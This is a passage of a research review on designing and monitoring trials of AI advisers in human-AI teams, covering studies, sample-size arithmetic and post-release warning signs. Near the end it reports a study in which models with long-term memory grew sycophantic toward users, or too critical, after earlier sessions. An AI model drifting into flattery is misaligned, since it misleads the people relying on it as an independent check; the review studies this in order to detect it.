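The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of random assignment, so the people with help may have differed from those without. If the people with help had been less able, though, they would probably have done worse on every kind of question, and they did better where the model was right. The "model wrong" rows are also based on the answers the model gave alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. For example, the model could search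 the web for factual questions when it answered alone but not when it helped people.

Two data-handling mistakes nearly misled the researchers, and either could spoil a trial comparing matching and diverging models. Some questions at first had about seven unassisted answers and three assisted ones. A vote of seven answers is more accurate than a vote of three, so assistance wrongly appeared harmful. On another set of questions, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help.

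Software that chose between the human and the model answer did no better. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source, the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the researchers picked those rules using the test results. Selection helps only if people correct more of the model's answers than they spoil on the questions the software sends them. If it sent them a random half of the questions, they would correct the model's answer on 6.4% of all questions and spoil it on 7.8%. Selecting by confidence could not do much better, because both people and models were often confident when wrong.

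Xu and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar gap in May 2026 with GPT-5-mini and 1,886 questions. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the best selection rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

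They also showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second rise could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the later study, this help did not make people correct the model's mistakes less often. One possible reason is that the model's explanations were less convincing because it was unsure on all of these questions. However, the test covered only 122 questions.

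### How many judgements the trial needs

Shi and colleagues' results give a starting point for planning. Suppose unassisted doctors are right on 37% of the cases a model gets wrong, and the designer wants to detect a fall to 27% with advice. With an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.27 × 0.73) / (0.37 − 0.27)² ≈ 340 judgements

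These judgements must all be on cases the model gets wrong, so if it errs on a third of cases, each arm needs about 1,000 judgements in total.

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. If each doctor judges m of the relevant cases and the correlation between her results is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 such cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 650 judgements from 65 doctors instead of 340 from 34. In Shi and colleagues' study, only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers to 640 questions about unsafe plans, or about 175 answers each.

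The cases need to vary too. If every doctor sees the same 10 model errors, adding doctors won't show whether the result holds for other errors.

Comparing the two models' effects on corrections takes roughly twice as many judgements per arm, because each effect is a difference from unassisted doctors. Differences in team accuracy are even harder to detect, and telling 78.0% from 79.4%, as in the first two rows of the earlier example, would take about 13,400 independent judgements per arm. A small trial that finds no difference in team accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. Giving all arms the same cases helps, because the analysis can then account for how hard each case is.

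### The trials that come closest

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study is the closest to the trial described here. It involved 901 people and three tasks: judging ages, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and predicting whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Participants judged 25 cases with feedback and 25 without, answering before and after each piece of advice.

People rated the human-like advisers as more useful, accurate and predictable than equally accurate advisers that made less human-like errors. They were also more likely to accept advice that contradicted them when it came from a human-like adviser. But the less human-like advisers contradicted people more often, so they changed more answers overall. In an exploratory analysis, the less human-like advisers improved people's accuracy slightly more, though they also fell further short of the improvement they could have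 made.

That is the pattern in the first two rows of the example, where people trust the diverging adviser less but the team does slightly better. It is also the best direct evidence on the choice, although the researchers wrote the advice themselves and it gave only an answer, with no explanation. A language model's explanation might help people recognise a good correction, or make a bad one more convincing.

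Anthis and colleagues randomised whether a generative AI tool failed on easy or hard diagrams, but they measured what people would pay to use it, not how well people and the tool performed together. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, randomised an assistant's manner rather than how human-like its reasoning was. In one experiment, ChatGPT was either empathic or formal, and in the other, a voice assistant varied in helpfulness and in how human it sounded.

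No published trial appears to have randomised how human-like a language model's reasoning is, while holding its accuracy constant, and measured the team's decisions. In 2025, Jain called for experiments that vary how closely a person's and an assistant's understanding agree and test the effect on trust and performance.

The same gap exists for memory, because Wang and colleagues gave human-like limits to simulated users, not to assistants people work with. A trial could compare two assistants that each keep 80 of 100 details from earlier sessions, one losing the details people usually forget and the other losing different ones. Sessions would need to be days apart so that the users forget too. Researchers would count how many details each team could recall and how often users wrongly assumed that the assistant had kept something. They could also ask users questions from *What should AI forget?*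 (2026), such as how much mental effort it took to manage what the system saved and whether its memory was always clear.

### Signs of failure after release

A trial lasts hours or weeks, and both the users and the assistant can change afterwards. Most real cases have no confirmed answer at the time, so to keep testing, the designer needs a small, regular supply of cases that do. Doctors, for example, could agree to occasionally diagnose one past case without help and another with advice the designer knows is wrong. They would see the right answer immediately after each case.

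The clearest warning would be doctors correcting the model less often on these cases while their overall accuracy holds steady or rises. Average accuracy alone would have hidden the problem in Shi and colleagues' data. If doctors' unaided errors also start to resemble the model's, they are probably learning its mistakes, but if the resemblance appears only in their assisted answers, the interface is the likelier cause.

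Fewer overrides and faster decisions are harder to interpret, because they can occur either when the model has improved or when doctors have stopped checking it. The designer should therefore look at them alongside the known cases. A sudden rise in wrong overrides after an update suggests that the model now fails on cases where users haven't learned to expect it.

Satisfaction surveys will miss some of an assistant's effects on a team. Riedl and colleagues found that an assistant's influence on people's language and teamwork could persist after it was gone, even when people reported little trust in it. In a hospital, a doctor who has used the assistant may pass on its framing of a case to a colleague, whose second opinion could then be less independent than it looks.

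An assistant with a long-term memory can also drift without any update to the model. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) compared six leading models with and without memories from earlier, harmless sessions. The models became more sycophantic in judging mathematical work, arguments and poems after users had sought emotional support, and too critical after users had described being harmed by uncritical feedback. An assistant that began as a useful check on one doctor could therefore come to agree with her too readily, while the same model stayed independent of her colleagues. The designer can test for this by running a fixed set of cases through the assistant with and without the doctor's stored memories.
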